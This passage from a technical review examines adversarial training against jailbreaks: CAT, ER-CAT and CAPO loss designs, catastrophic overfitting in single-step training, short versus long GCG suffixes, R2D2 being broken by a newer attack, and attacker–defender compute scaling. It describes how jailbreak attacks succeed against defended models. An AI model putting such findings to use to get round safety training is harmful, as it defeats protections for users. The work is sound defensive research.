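Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with different radii and loss settings. The models ranged from highly robust ones with no measurable ability on MMLU to ones that were slightly more capable than the original but easier to attack. The main text associates larger radii with more robustness and less ability, but the appendix reports the opposite, with attacks becoming easier and the MMLU score rising from 0 to about 0.39 as the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text's version is more plausible, but the contradiction makes the experiment weak evidence about the effect of the radius.

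They also reduced the attack on Gemma from ten steps to one, with a step as long as the radius. With one step, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, a difference of only four requests out of 40. The MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4.

Across models, loss under continuous attacks and loss under GCG correlated at 0.99. This suggests that strength in embedding space carries over to attacks made of words, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

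The theorem by Fu and Wang offers a more general argument that a larger radius helps. Their simplified transformer reads $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, an attack shifts the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. The test attack, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix, shifts the raw inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$. The trained model's error $\mathcal{R}$ under the test attack then satisfies

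$$\mathcal{R} \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs along each of its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Increasing the radius lowers the bound by an amount that depends on the matrix. For a fixed matrix, a radius of half $\sigma_{\min}$ lowers the first term by 6% compared with no attack, and a radius of twice $\sigma_{\min}$ lowers it by 94%.

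Trainers can't use the theorem to choose a radius, partly because it doesn't give a point at which the radius becomes too large. As $\epsilon$ grows with the matrix unchanged, the model's prediction shrinks towards zero for every input. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly stable under attack but useless. The bound keeps falling anyway, because the proof discards a term that rewards accurate predictions. The proof also uses a simpler substitute for the training loss.

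The bound also gets worse if some singular values are very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore propose embedding-regularised CAT (ER-CAT), which adds a penalty on their spread around the mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} + \beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

They tested it on six chat models with the radius fixed at 0.05. Utility in the table is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length. Attack success rates are averages over five tries per prompt. In cells with two numbers, the first is for CAT and the second is for ER-CAT.

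| Model | Utility before training (%) | Utility (%) | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9 | 36.7 → 65.1 | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 | 15.8 → 29.1 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7 | 67.5 → 65.8 | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0 | 45.7 → 29.7 | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.1 | 77.1 → 74.1 | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 |
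| Gemma 2B | 64.0 | 41.8 → 40.4 | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 |

Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful but somewhat easier to attack. Llama 2 became clearly more robust and lost a little utility. Llama 3.1 lost a third of its remaining utility and gained very little protection. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off, but they also changed the weight of the adversarial loss, from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. The lower weight alone might raise utility, even without the penalty. Training CAT with a weight of 0.1 would show whether it does.

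Differences of a few points may also be noise, since GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 16.4%, 30.0% and 17.0% with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. As Fu and Wang increased the radius from 0 to 0.1, CAT's utility on Vicuna fell quickly, while ER-CAT's robustness stayed similar to CAT's. On Qwen, ER-CAT was less sensitive to the radius. If that result holds up, the regulariser's main practical benefit may be to limit the damage from a poorly chosen radius.

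### The loss cut-off

CAT's away loss has no natural stopping point. Training can keep lowering it by making an already improbable harmful answer even less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this loss tended to dominate training, and that models which pushed it too far stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore flatten the toward and away losses once they pass a threshold $c$:

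$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}' > c\\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}' \le c\end{cases}$$

Past the threshold, the gradient on the weights is a thousandth of its normal size. The paper prints the inequalities reversed, which would weaken training on the prompts the model handles worst. The version here matches both the purpose of the cut-off and the appendix, which describes clamping low values.

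For most models the threshold is 0.5 for the toward loss and −5 for the away loss. If the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, as is usual, training largely stops making the refusal more likely once its tokens have a typical probability of about 61%. It largely stops making the harmful answer less likely once its tokens have a typical probability of about 0.7%. Fu and Wang found that these settings reduced utility too much and relaxed them to 1.0 and −3, or about 37% and 5%. With CAT, the change raised utility on four of their six models, for example from 23.6% to 36.7% on Vicuna. It made almost no difference on Llama 2 and lowered utility on Llama 3.1 from 52.5% to 45.7%. Fu and Wang compared only utility, so the effect on robustness is unknown. Hu and colleagues put no limit on the radius and also removed the thresholds.

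A cut-off can act as a per-example control even though $\epsilon$ is fixed, because prompts that the model already resists then have little influence on the update. This works only if the code applies the cut-off to each example before averaging over the batch, and the published formula is consistent with either order. Suppose a batch contains eight harmful requests, seven with an away loss of −8 and one with −1. A cut-off on each example nearly removes the influence of the seven and leaves the eighth at full strength. The batch average is about −7.1, so a cut-off on the average nearly removes the influence of all eight, including the one that the model still needs to learn to resist.

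Other losses have a similar control built in. LAT's away loss, $-\log(1-P(r))$, flattens out as the harmful answer $r$ becomes less likely. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability of $r$ is proportional to $P/(1-P)$, which is 1 when the probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this loss in CAT and could not find a model that was both robust and useful, but it worked for Sheshadri and colleagues. The two groups used different data, different attacks and different losses on harmless requests, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

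CAPO, a variant of CAT, gives each prompt a target instead. It minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

where $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a setting unrelated to the one in ER-CAT. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2. Training is satisfied with a prompt when the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer are about 7.4 times what they were originally, despite the attack. Prompts far from the target get a stronger push, and those past it get a push back. Because the square applies to each prompt before any averaging, this is definitely a per-example control. Lower values of $\beta$, which set a higher target, made Gemma harder to attack but less capable. Phi-3 did better with CAPO than with CAT: PAIR's success rate was 0% instead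 of 40%, and the model answered 90% of harmless test requests instead of 65%.

All of these controls change how much the model learns from an attack but leave the attack's strength the same. If a prompt passes the cut-off at a radius of 0.05, it gets another attack of radius 0.05 the next time it comes up. Training never tests whether an attack of radius 0.1 would succeed, and it runs ten gradient steps on an attack that it then mostly ignores. The loss threshold that Yu and colleagues used for images instead determines how far the search goes. A language-model trainer could combine the two ideas by increasing a prompt's radius once it passes the cut-off. This would require no extra attack, since CAT already computes the loss.

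### The missing experiment

None of these methods gives each prompt its own radius. He and colleagues suggest choosing the defended tokens and the share of removed neurons adaptively, but not the radius. Comparing published models can't show whether a per-prompt radius would help, because the models differ in their data, losses and cut-offs as well as their attacks.

A controlled experiment would start from one chat model and measure, for each harmful training prompt, the smallest radius at which an attack breaks the refusal. It would then compare four ways of training:

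- **Fixed:** every prompt gets the best single radius from a sweep.
- **Per-example:** each prompt gets a radius slightly above its own breaking point, up to a cap, with new measurements as training goes on.
- **Scheduled:** every prompt gets the average of the per-example radii at that point in training.
- **Shuffled:** the prompts get the same radii as in the per-example run, but in random order.

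The step size should grow with the radius, or attacks with a large radius may never reach the edge of it. All four runs should use the same data, loss weights, cut-offs and total computation, including the computation used to measure the breaking points. Each should be repeated with several random seeds, because results in ER-CAT varied so much between neighbouring settings. The tests should include GCG, PAIR and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

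The shuffled run matters most. If it does as well as the per-example run, any advantage over a fixed radius comes from training on a mixture of strengths, and individual prompts don't need to be measured. The scheduled run tests whether the benefit comes from changing the strength over time. Repeating all four runs without cut-offs would show whether the cut-offs already provide most of the benefit that a separate radius for each example could.

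## Does single-step training collapse in language models?

Continuous attacks on language models usually take eight or ten gradient steps per prompt, and each step requires a forward and backward pass through the model. Using a single step would save most of that computation. But training image classifiers on single-step attacks can suddenly destroy their robustness to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The evidence from language models is too indirect to show whether they collapse in the same way.

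### Catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers

The standard single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by the full perturbation radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM as too weak to train on. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that it can work nearly as well as multi-step training, and identified why earlier attempts had probably failed. The paper trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. Plain FGSM training gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. When each training attack started at a random point within the radius and took a step of 10, robust accuracy was 46.1%.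 With a step of 16, it was zero again. Training on seven-step PGD reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a collapse during training in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM, the training attack, would have concluded that the classifier had improved. The researchers also measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 when the loss is linear. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at an image had become almost useless as a guide to the rest of the permitted region.

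The collapse can happen even in a small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger radii.

Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained on multi-step PGD and found that robustness on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate. The error rate under attack then rose from 43.2% to 51.4% while robustness on the training images kept improving, which means the model was overfitting to the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as overfitting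 to the attack, and this ruins robustness on the training images too. Preventing catastrophic overfitting doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's classifiers still lost a little test robustness in long runs that never collapsed.

### Why a full step can miss the worst case

Suppose that shifting an input by $\delta$ changes the loss by $L(\delta)=\delta(6-\delta)$, and that the attack may shift it by up to 8 in either direction. At $\delta=0$, the clean loss is 0 and the gradient is 6, so FGSM takes the full step in the positive direction and reaches $L(8)=-16$. This makes the attacked input easier for the model than the original. A step of 3 would have reached the worst case, $L(3)=9$. A multi-step attack with steps of 1 also reaches it, because the gradient is positive until $\delta=3$, where it becomes zero.

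Training at $\delta=8$ does not lower the peak in the loss at $\delta=3$. In a network that has not collapsed, the loss is close to a straight line within the radius, so the full step raises it most. But FGSM training lowers the loss only at the full step, so the network can learn a curved loss that is low there and high at smaller steps.

A second example has the loss $L(\delta)=\delta(20-\delta)$. Its peak is at 10, outside the budget, so the full step of 8 is right and raises the loss to 96, while a step of 3 raises it only to 51. No fixed step suits both examples, because 8 fails completely on the first and 3 is needlessly weak on the second.

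The trainer can estimate the right length from how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient is $g$ at the start and $g'$ after a trial step of length $a$, a quadratic loss peaks at

$$\frac{a}{1-g'/g}$$

In the first example, a trial step of 1 lowers the gradient from 6 to 4, which gives a step of 3. In the second, it lowers the gradient from 20 to 18, which gives a step of 10, but the budget limits the step to 8.

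### Noise, smoothness penalties and step sizes

Wong and colleagues thought random starting points helped by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every perturbation in ten-step PGD training to the edge of its range, which removed the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation shorter. With early stopping, FGSM reached 45.4% using a step of 7 and no random start, and 45.6% using a step of 10 and a random start. Random starts raised the largest workable radius only from 6 to 9.

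A later method, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise and doesn't pull the result back inside the radius. According to De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, strong noise is enough for smaller perturbations, but larger ones need a penalty that keeps the loss close to a straight line. GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, is the best known:

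$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x),\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x+\eta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise within the radius. GradAlign prevented collapse even at a radius of 32, but training took about three times as long. De Palma and colleagues show that certified training can also prevent collapse. Certified training limits how far any permitted perturbation could move the network's outputs.

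Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, set the step separately for each picture. They had sorted the training pictures by the size of their gradients. When they made the step too long, the loss became distorted first on the tenth of pictures with the largest gradients, and networks trained only on large-gradient pictures collapsed at shorter steps than others. Their method, ATAS, therefore gives those pictures shorter steps. With their CIFAR-10 settings, the step for picture $i$ is

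$$\alpha_i=\frac{16}{1+\lVert g_i\rVert/0.01}$$

where $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is a running average of the gradient's size. A picture with an average of 0.01 gets a step of 8, and one with 0.03 gets a step of 4. Each attack starts from the picture's perturbation in the previous epoch, so even short steps can reach the full radius over time. The gradient is already part of the attack, so the rule costs almost nothing.

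Huang and colleagues compared the remedies at a radius of 8. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training attack | 18-layer network (%) | Larger network (%) | Hours, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| One step, GradAlign | 43.4 | 39.4 | 3.8 |
| One step from previous perturbation, fixed length | 42.5 | 46.8 | 1.7 |
| One step from previous perturbation, length per picture (ATAS) | 45.4 | 48.7 | 1.6 |
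| Ten-step PGD | 46.0 | 51.3 | 8.5 |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison for per-example strength because they differ only in the step size. The gain is two to three points, and since neither method collapsed, it must come from better attacks. In another experiment, random-start training with per-picture steps stayed robust on the larger network. Its average step was 10.8, longer than the fixed step of 8, so shorter attacks can't explain why it didn't collapse. Assigning the same steps to pictures at random would show how much it matters to match each step to its picture.

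Gradient size is only a stand-in for curvature, however, so ATAS works only where large gradients and sharp curvature go together, as they seem to on CIFAR-10. Of the two invented examples, the one with the larger gradient needs the longer step, but ATAS would give it the shorter one. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative by Jie-Chao Zhao and colleagues (2025), which sets each picture's step from the similarity between the random starting noise and the gradient's direction.

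### SORA

Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, estimates curvature in much the same way as the formula for the invented examples. They had noticed that a collapsed classifier resists single steps of some lengths and not others. One that they trained at a radius of 8 did well against a step of 6 but badly against a step of 2. SORA limits the step to

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\Big),\qquad r=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

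where $g$ is the gradient before the attack step and $g'$ the gradient after it. The ratio $r$ is 1 when the loss is a straight line. On the scale of 0 to 255, $\alpha_0$ is about 5 and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 16, so the limit is 16 when $r$ is above roughly 0.68, about 10 when $r$ is 0.5 and about 5 when $r$ is 0. Each colour value then gets a random step between zero and the limit.

SORA's schedule is adaptive, but it doesn't set strength per example. It averages $r$ over earlier batches and applies one limit to every picture in the next batch. This adds almost no computation, because the weight update already does nearly all the work of computing $g'$.

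SORA's advantage over noise is largest on difficult datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, against 1.9% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the scores were 18.6% and 15.5%. SORA's clean accuracy was also higher, by ten points on PathMNIST and eight on the ImageNet subset. The researchers ran each competing method with the best single configuration from earlier work, which favours SORA because it was designed to need no tuning. However, they report that they searched for other settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so adjusting the step had little effect there.

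On PathMNIST, removing SORA's fitted step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing its random sampling cut it only to 45.4%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the length of the step matters much more than randomness. SORA fits one step length for all examples, so the result also shows that a trainer can get much of the protection without measuring individual examples.

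### Weight drift or a hidden backdoor

Two papers from 2026 try to explain what happens inside the network. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't reverse the collapse. Pan trained a classifier with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, together with their running average. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by between 69% and 77%. Because the loss is so flat along this line, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back.

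If the drift is mostly random, it should largely cancel out in the running average, and resetting the weights to that average should restore robustness. The average did hold 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan tested the reset on a stronger training method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, returning the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD fell more than 8 points below its best. With this rule, none of four runs collapsed, and only one needed the reset. In that run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and lowered the final AutoAttack score from 50.6% to 7.9%.

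Four successes are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also fails on plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well, even though Pan measured the drift in that setting. The finding that the training loss is flat is therefore better supported than the idea that the drift is random.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed classifier to one with a backdoor. They argue that FGSM's perturbations develop a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns a separate pathway for recognising the class from it. If so, the network should classify attacked training pictures at least as well as clean ones, and they found that it did. Preventing the pattern should also prevent the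 collapse. To test this, they penalised perturbations that resemble the average for their class and trained at a radius of 16. Final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 34.0% with the penalty and 0.0% without it, although clean accuracy fell from 80.8% to 73.3%.

The penalty might work for another reason, such as making the gradients smoother. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped completely afterwards. They take this as a sign that the separate pathway dominates the gradient, but the result is hard to interpret because complete overlap makes class patterns unlikely, unless they are very faint.

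Both explanations could be true, since one concerns why the weights don't return and the other concerns what the network has learned. They differ on how accurate the network can be under FGSM after the collapse. Pan describes FGSM as having no effect by then, in which case accuracy under FGSM should approach clean accuracy but not exceed it. If the perturbation acts as a trigger, accuracy could exceed clean accuracy. A more direct test would be to add one class's average perturbation to new pictures and check whether the network's answers shift towards that class.

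In Pan's data, 16% of the validation pictures that were robust at first lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median picture did. Pictures with small margins tended to lose it first, and the order was similar in a second training run. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' claim that some examples are more vulnerable. It also complicates Teymourian and colleagues' case for a single limit, which depends on the collapse affecting all the data. But the main drop in robustness took only 75 batches, so a rule that updates each picture's step once per epoch would probably react too late. Such a rule has to keep the vulnerable pictures on suitable steps from the start.

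### Evidence from language models

The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes training on single-step attacks on the embeddings. On 1,000 film reviews, single-step and multi-step attacks moved the embedding in the same direction along more than 90% of its dimensions, both for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and for one trained on multi-step attacks. This agreement suggests that the extra steps add little while the loss is smooth.

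Image classifiers show similar agreement between attacks shortly before they collapse. If two attacks agree in sign on 90% of dimensions, the cosine between their signs is 0.8. Pan measured a cosine of 0.82 between FGSM and PGD directions at the last checkpoint before collapse and 0.00 at the next. Measuring the agreement late in single-step training would be more informative. The text method also starts each attack from an earlier perturbation. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, starting from the previous batch's perturbation was enough to avoid collapse, so success with this method wouldn't show that plain single-step training is safe.

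Poor robustness in a text classifier isn't evidence of collapse either. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) found that training with attacks on the embeddings mainly improved performance on new data, while training with attacks on the input text gave better robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that embedding shifts don't resemble real attacks on text. That mismatch would limit robustness from the start, without any sudden loss.

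In the most relevant result for chat models, Xhonneux and colleagues found that one-step training protected Gemma against GCG about as well as ten-step training. A collapsed image classifier resists almost nothing except the attack it was trained on, so this is evidence against a complete collapse in that run. But it doesn't show how well the model would resist a multi-step attack on its embeddings.

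None of these results shows or rules out a collapse in a language model. The CIFAR-10 classifiers collapsed after 13 to 23 epochs, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a collapse on ImageNet after three, so it isn't safe to assume that fine-tuning is too short for one.

How the attack measures distance may also matter. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) found that image classifiers collapsed when the radius limited the largest change to any value, but stayed stable when it limited straight-line distance, which most published embedding attacks also limit. But their straight-line attacks were much smaller. The limit was 32, whereas changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 covers a straight-line distance of 443. Xhonneux and colleagues' steps also follow the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does.

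### How to detect a collapse

A trainer can check for collapse by regularly attacking the same harmful prompts with both the one-step training attack and a multi-step attack that has the same radius but smaller steps. Some of the prompts should come from the training set and some from outside it. The probability of the harmful answer is a better measure of attack success than a judge's verdict, because it takes less compute and avoids the judge's errors. The trainer can then tell the two kinds of overfitting apart by comparing success across the attacks and prompt sets.

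| | One-step attack, training prompts | Multi-step attack, training prompts | Multi-step attack, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy training | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Drops suddenly | Jumps | Jumps |
| Robust overfitting | Falls | Keeps falling | Rises slowly |

The second attack must be strong enough to reveal a collapse. After Pan's classifier collapsed, its accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack broke the model. Ten small steps are a sensible minimum, with several random starting points. Adding single-step attacks at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the usual length takes little compute and can help, because a collapsed model may resist only the step length it trained on.

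The cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step gives an earlier warning. In Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy became visible. For a chat model, both gradients should come from the loss that the attack uses, because the weight update also includes the refusal and utility losses, and their gradients could hide the change.

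Finding no collapse is weak evidence unless the experiment used conditions likely to cause it. One run should therefore use the conditions that reliably make image classifiers collapse: no random start, a step at least as long as the radius, and many passes through the data. If the model collapses, the trainer can test whether shortening the step or fitting it to each prompt prevents the collapse. If the model stays robust, single-step training is probably safe for that model at that radius.

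## Does training on weak attacks protect against stronger ones of the same kind?

Training on weak attacks often protects a model against stronger ones of the same kind. Developers would like to rely on this because strong attacks take a lot of compute to produce. But an attacker with a much larger budget can usually overcome the protection, and one with a better search method may not need the larger budget. Even a model that doesn't collapse during training may learn to resist attacks only up to the strength it saw there.

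### Short suffixes and long ones

The most optimistic evidence concerns the length of adversarial suffixes. Longer suffixes tend to work better, but finding them takes more memory and time. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short suffixes is enough to defend against long ones. According to their theorem, the length of the training suffixes needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the suffixes the model must withstand.

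Like Fu and Wang's later result on the perturbation radius, the theorem concerns a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from $N$ worked examples. Here the attack adds a suffix of $M$ more examples and may shift each of their inputs by up to $\epsilon$ to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If the model trains on suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and then faces suffixes of length $M_{\text{test}}$, its error satisfies

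$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;c_1 d+\frac{c_2 d^2}{N}+c_3 N^2 r^4,\qquad r=\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each input and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. The proof covers a model with a single linear attention layer. It assumes small starting weights of a particular form and unlimited training on an upper bound of the true loss. Neither suffix may be much longer than the $N$ clean examples, and $\epsilon$, which is the same in training and testing, must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

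Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. With 20 tokens in both training and testing, the ratio $r$ is 0.22. Testing with 80 tokens doubles it to 0.45, and training with 40 brings it back to 0.22, so doubling the training length makes up for a fourfold increase in the test length. For a model trained on 11 tokens, however, going from 11 test tokens to 120 makes the last term about 120 times as large, so 11 training tokens can't be assumed to be enough against 120 just because the square root of 120 is about 11.

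The bound is also too loose to guarantee a useful model. As in Fu and Wang's proof, it is missing a term that rewards accurate predictions, so it never falls below four times the error of a model that always predicts zero. The theorem suggests how vulnerability might grow with suffix length, but the evidence for training on short suffixes comes from the experiments.

Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The training attacks were also weaker because they used 150 search steps, compared with 500 in the tests. An attack counted as a success if any of ten sampled answers was harmful. The table gives GCG's success rate on 100 harmful requests for two of the models.

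| Model | Training suffix | 5 test tokens (%) | 20 test tokens (%) | 40 test tokens (%) | 80 test tokens (%) | 120 test tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20 tokens | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 tokens | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 tokens | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 tokens | 11 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The protection is good, even against suffixes six times as long as those used in training. But the results barely follow the square-root relation. As the test suffix grows from 5 to 120 tokens, the last term of the bound grows 576-fold, while the attack success rate rises from 8% to 11% against Mistral and falls against Llama 3. These results don't contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can be loose, but they don't support it.

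Fu and colleagues find correlations above 0.7 between the ratio and GCG's success rate on every model, across all 48 combinations of training and test length. Much of the correlation may come from the poor protection that very short suffixes give, since the ratio is largest when the training suffix has only 5 or 10 tokens. A simpler rule of training on at least 20 tokens would fit the table about as well.

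The rule also saves less time than you might expect from the theorem. Training Vicuna took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

Training with longer suffixes did not consistently help against BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. With 120-token test suffixes, BEAST's success rate rose from 11% to 22% on Mistral when the GCG suffixes used in training were lengthened from 20 to 30 tokens, but fell from 15% to 10% on Llama 3. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well and that developers may need to train on several.

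### R2D2 and a better search

R2D2 supports that suggestion. Running a full GCG search for every training example would have been too slow, so Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, kept a pool of 180 attacks and updated them during training. Each update ran only five search steps against the current model, but it started from the attack's last result, so an attack could become much stronger over time than five steps would make it.

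In their tests, GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The two models differ in more than adversarial training, but at the time this looked like strong evidence that training on partial attacks, which take less compute, could protect against full ones. Later in 2024, Hu, Yu and colleagues reported in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* that a new token-level attack succeeded against R2D2 26.5% of the time. Earlier token-level attacks had almost always failed against it.

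The new attack used slightly less computation than a standard GCG attack, so a larger budget doesn't explain the difference. R2D2 must still have been vulnerable to many suffixes that GCG could no longer find. The max-margin image classifiers similarly looked robust until someone attacked them with a different loss. But R2D2 still resisted the new attack on about three-quarters of requests, so its training probably did more than make its weaknesses harder for GCG to find.

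Mazeika and colleagues had themselves warned that robust training might need several diverse attacks. More GCG steps in training might not have helped, because if the search has stopped finding suffixes that work, running it longer may not give the model anything new to learn from.

### How attack and defence scale with compute

Howe and colleagues measured how much attackers and defenders gain from more compute. They adversarially trained Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion) on classification tasks. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the GCG attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

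Training on attacks of at most 64 search steps also made models of every size more robust to 128-step attacks. An earlier version of the work, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, trained models on ten-step attacks and tested them on 30-step ones. The trained models failed more often against 30 steps than against ten, but less often than undefended models, which failed almost every time.

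These tests only doubled or tripled the number of steps. To describe what happens as the budget keeps growing, Howe and colleagues relate the success rate $\rho$ to the attack compute $\kappa$ by

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=C\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the attack. The odds of success keep rising with compute, so there is no budget beyond which the model is safe. What training can do is make success more expensive. On the spam-filtering task, a small amount of adversarial training cut the success rate of one attack budget from 50% to under 10%, which reduces the odds at least ninefold. If $a$ is 1 and training leaves it unchanged, the attacker can get back to 50% with about nine times the compute. If $a$ is 0.5, it takes about 81 times as much.

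The researchers then plotted $A$, the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on one input, against $D$, the compute used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line with slope $s$, so that $A\propto D^{s}$. On the spam task, $s$ was below 1 for every model size, which means that an attacker who doubles their compute whenever the defender does will gradually win. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the amount the attacker needs.

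A slope compares how fast the attacker's and developer's compute grow, not how much they use in total. The developer trains the model once, but the attacker needs compute for every input, so attacks can still take a lot of compute in practice when the slope is low. The results also depend on using GCG as the training attack. Howe and colleagues point out that latent attacks find training examples with less compute and might improve the developer's position.

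Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. They also took more compute to attack after a given amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from classifiers. Without adversarial training, size doesn't reliably help. *Risk Under Pressure (2026)*, which compares three sizes of Qwen chat model by the compute needed to break them, also found no consistent gain from size alone.

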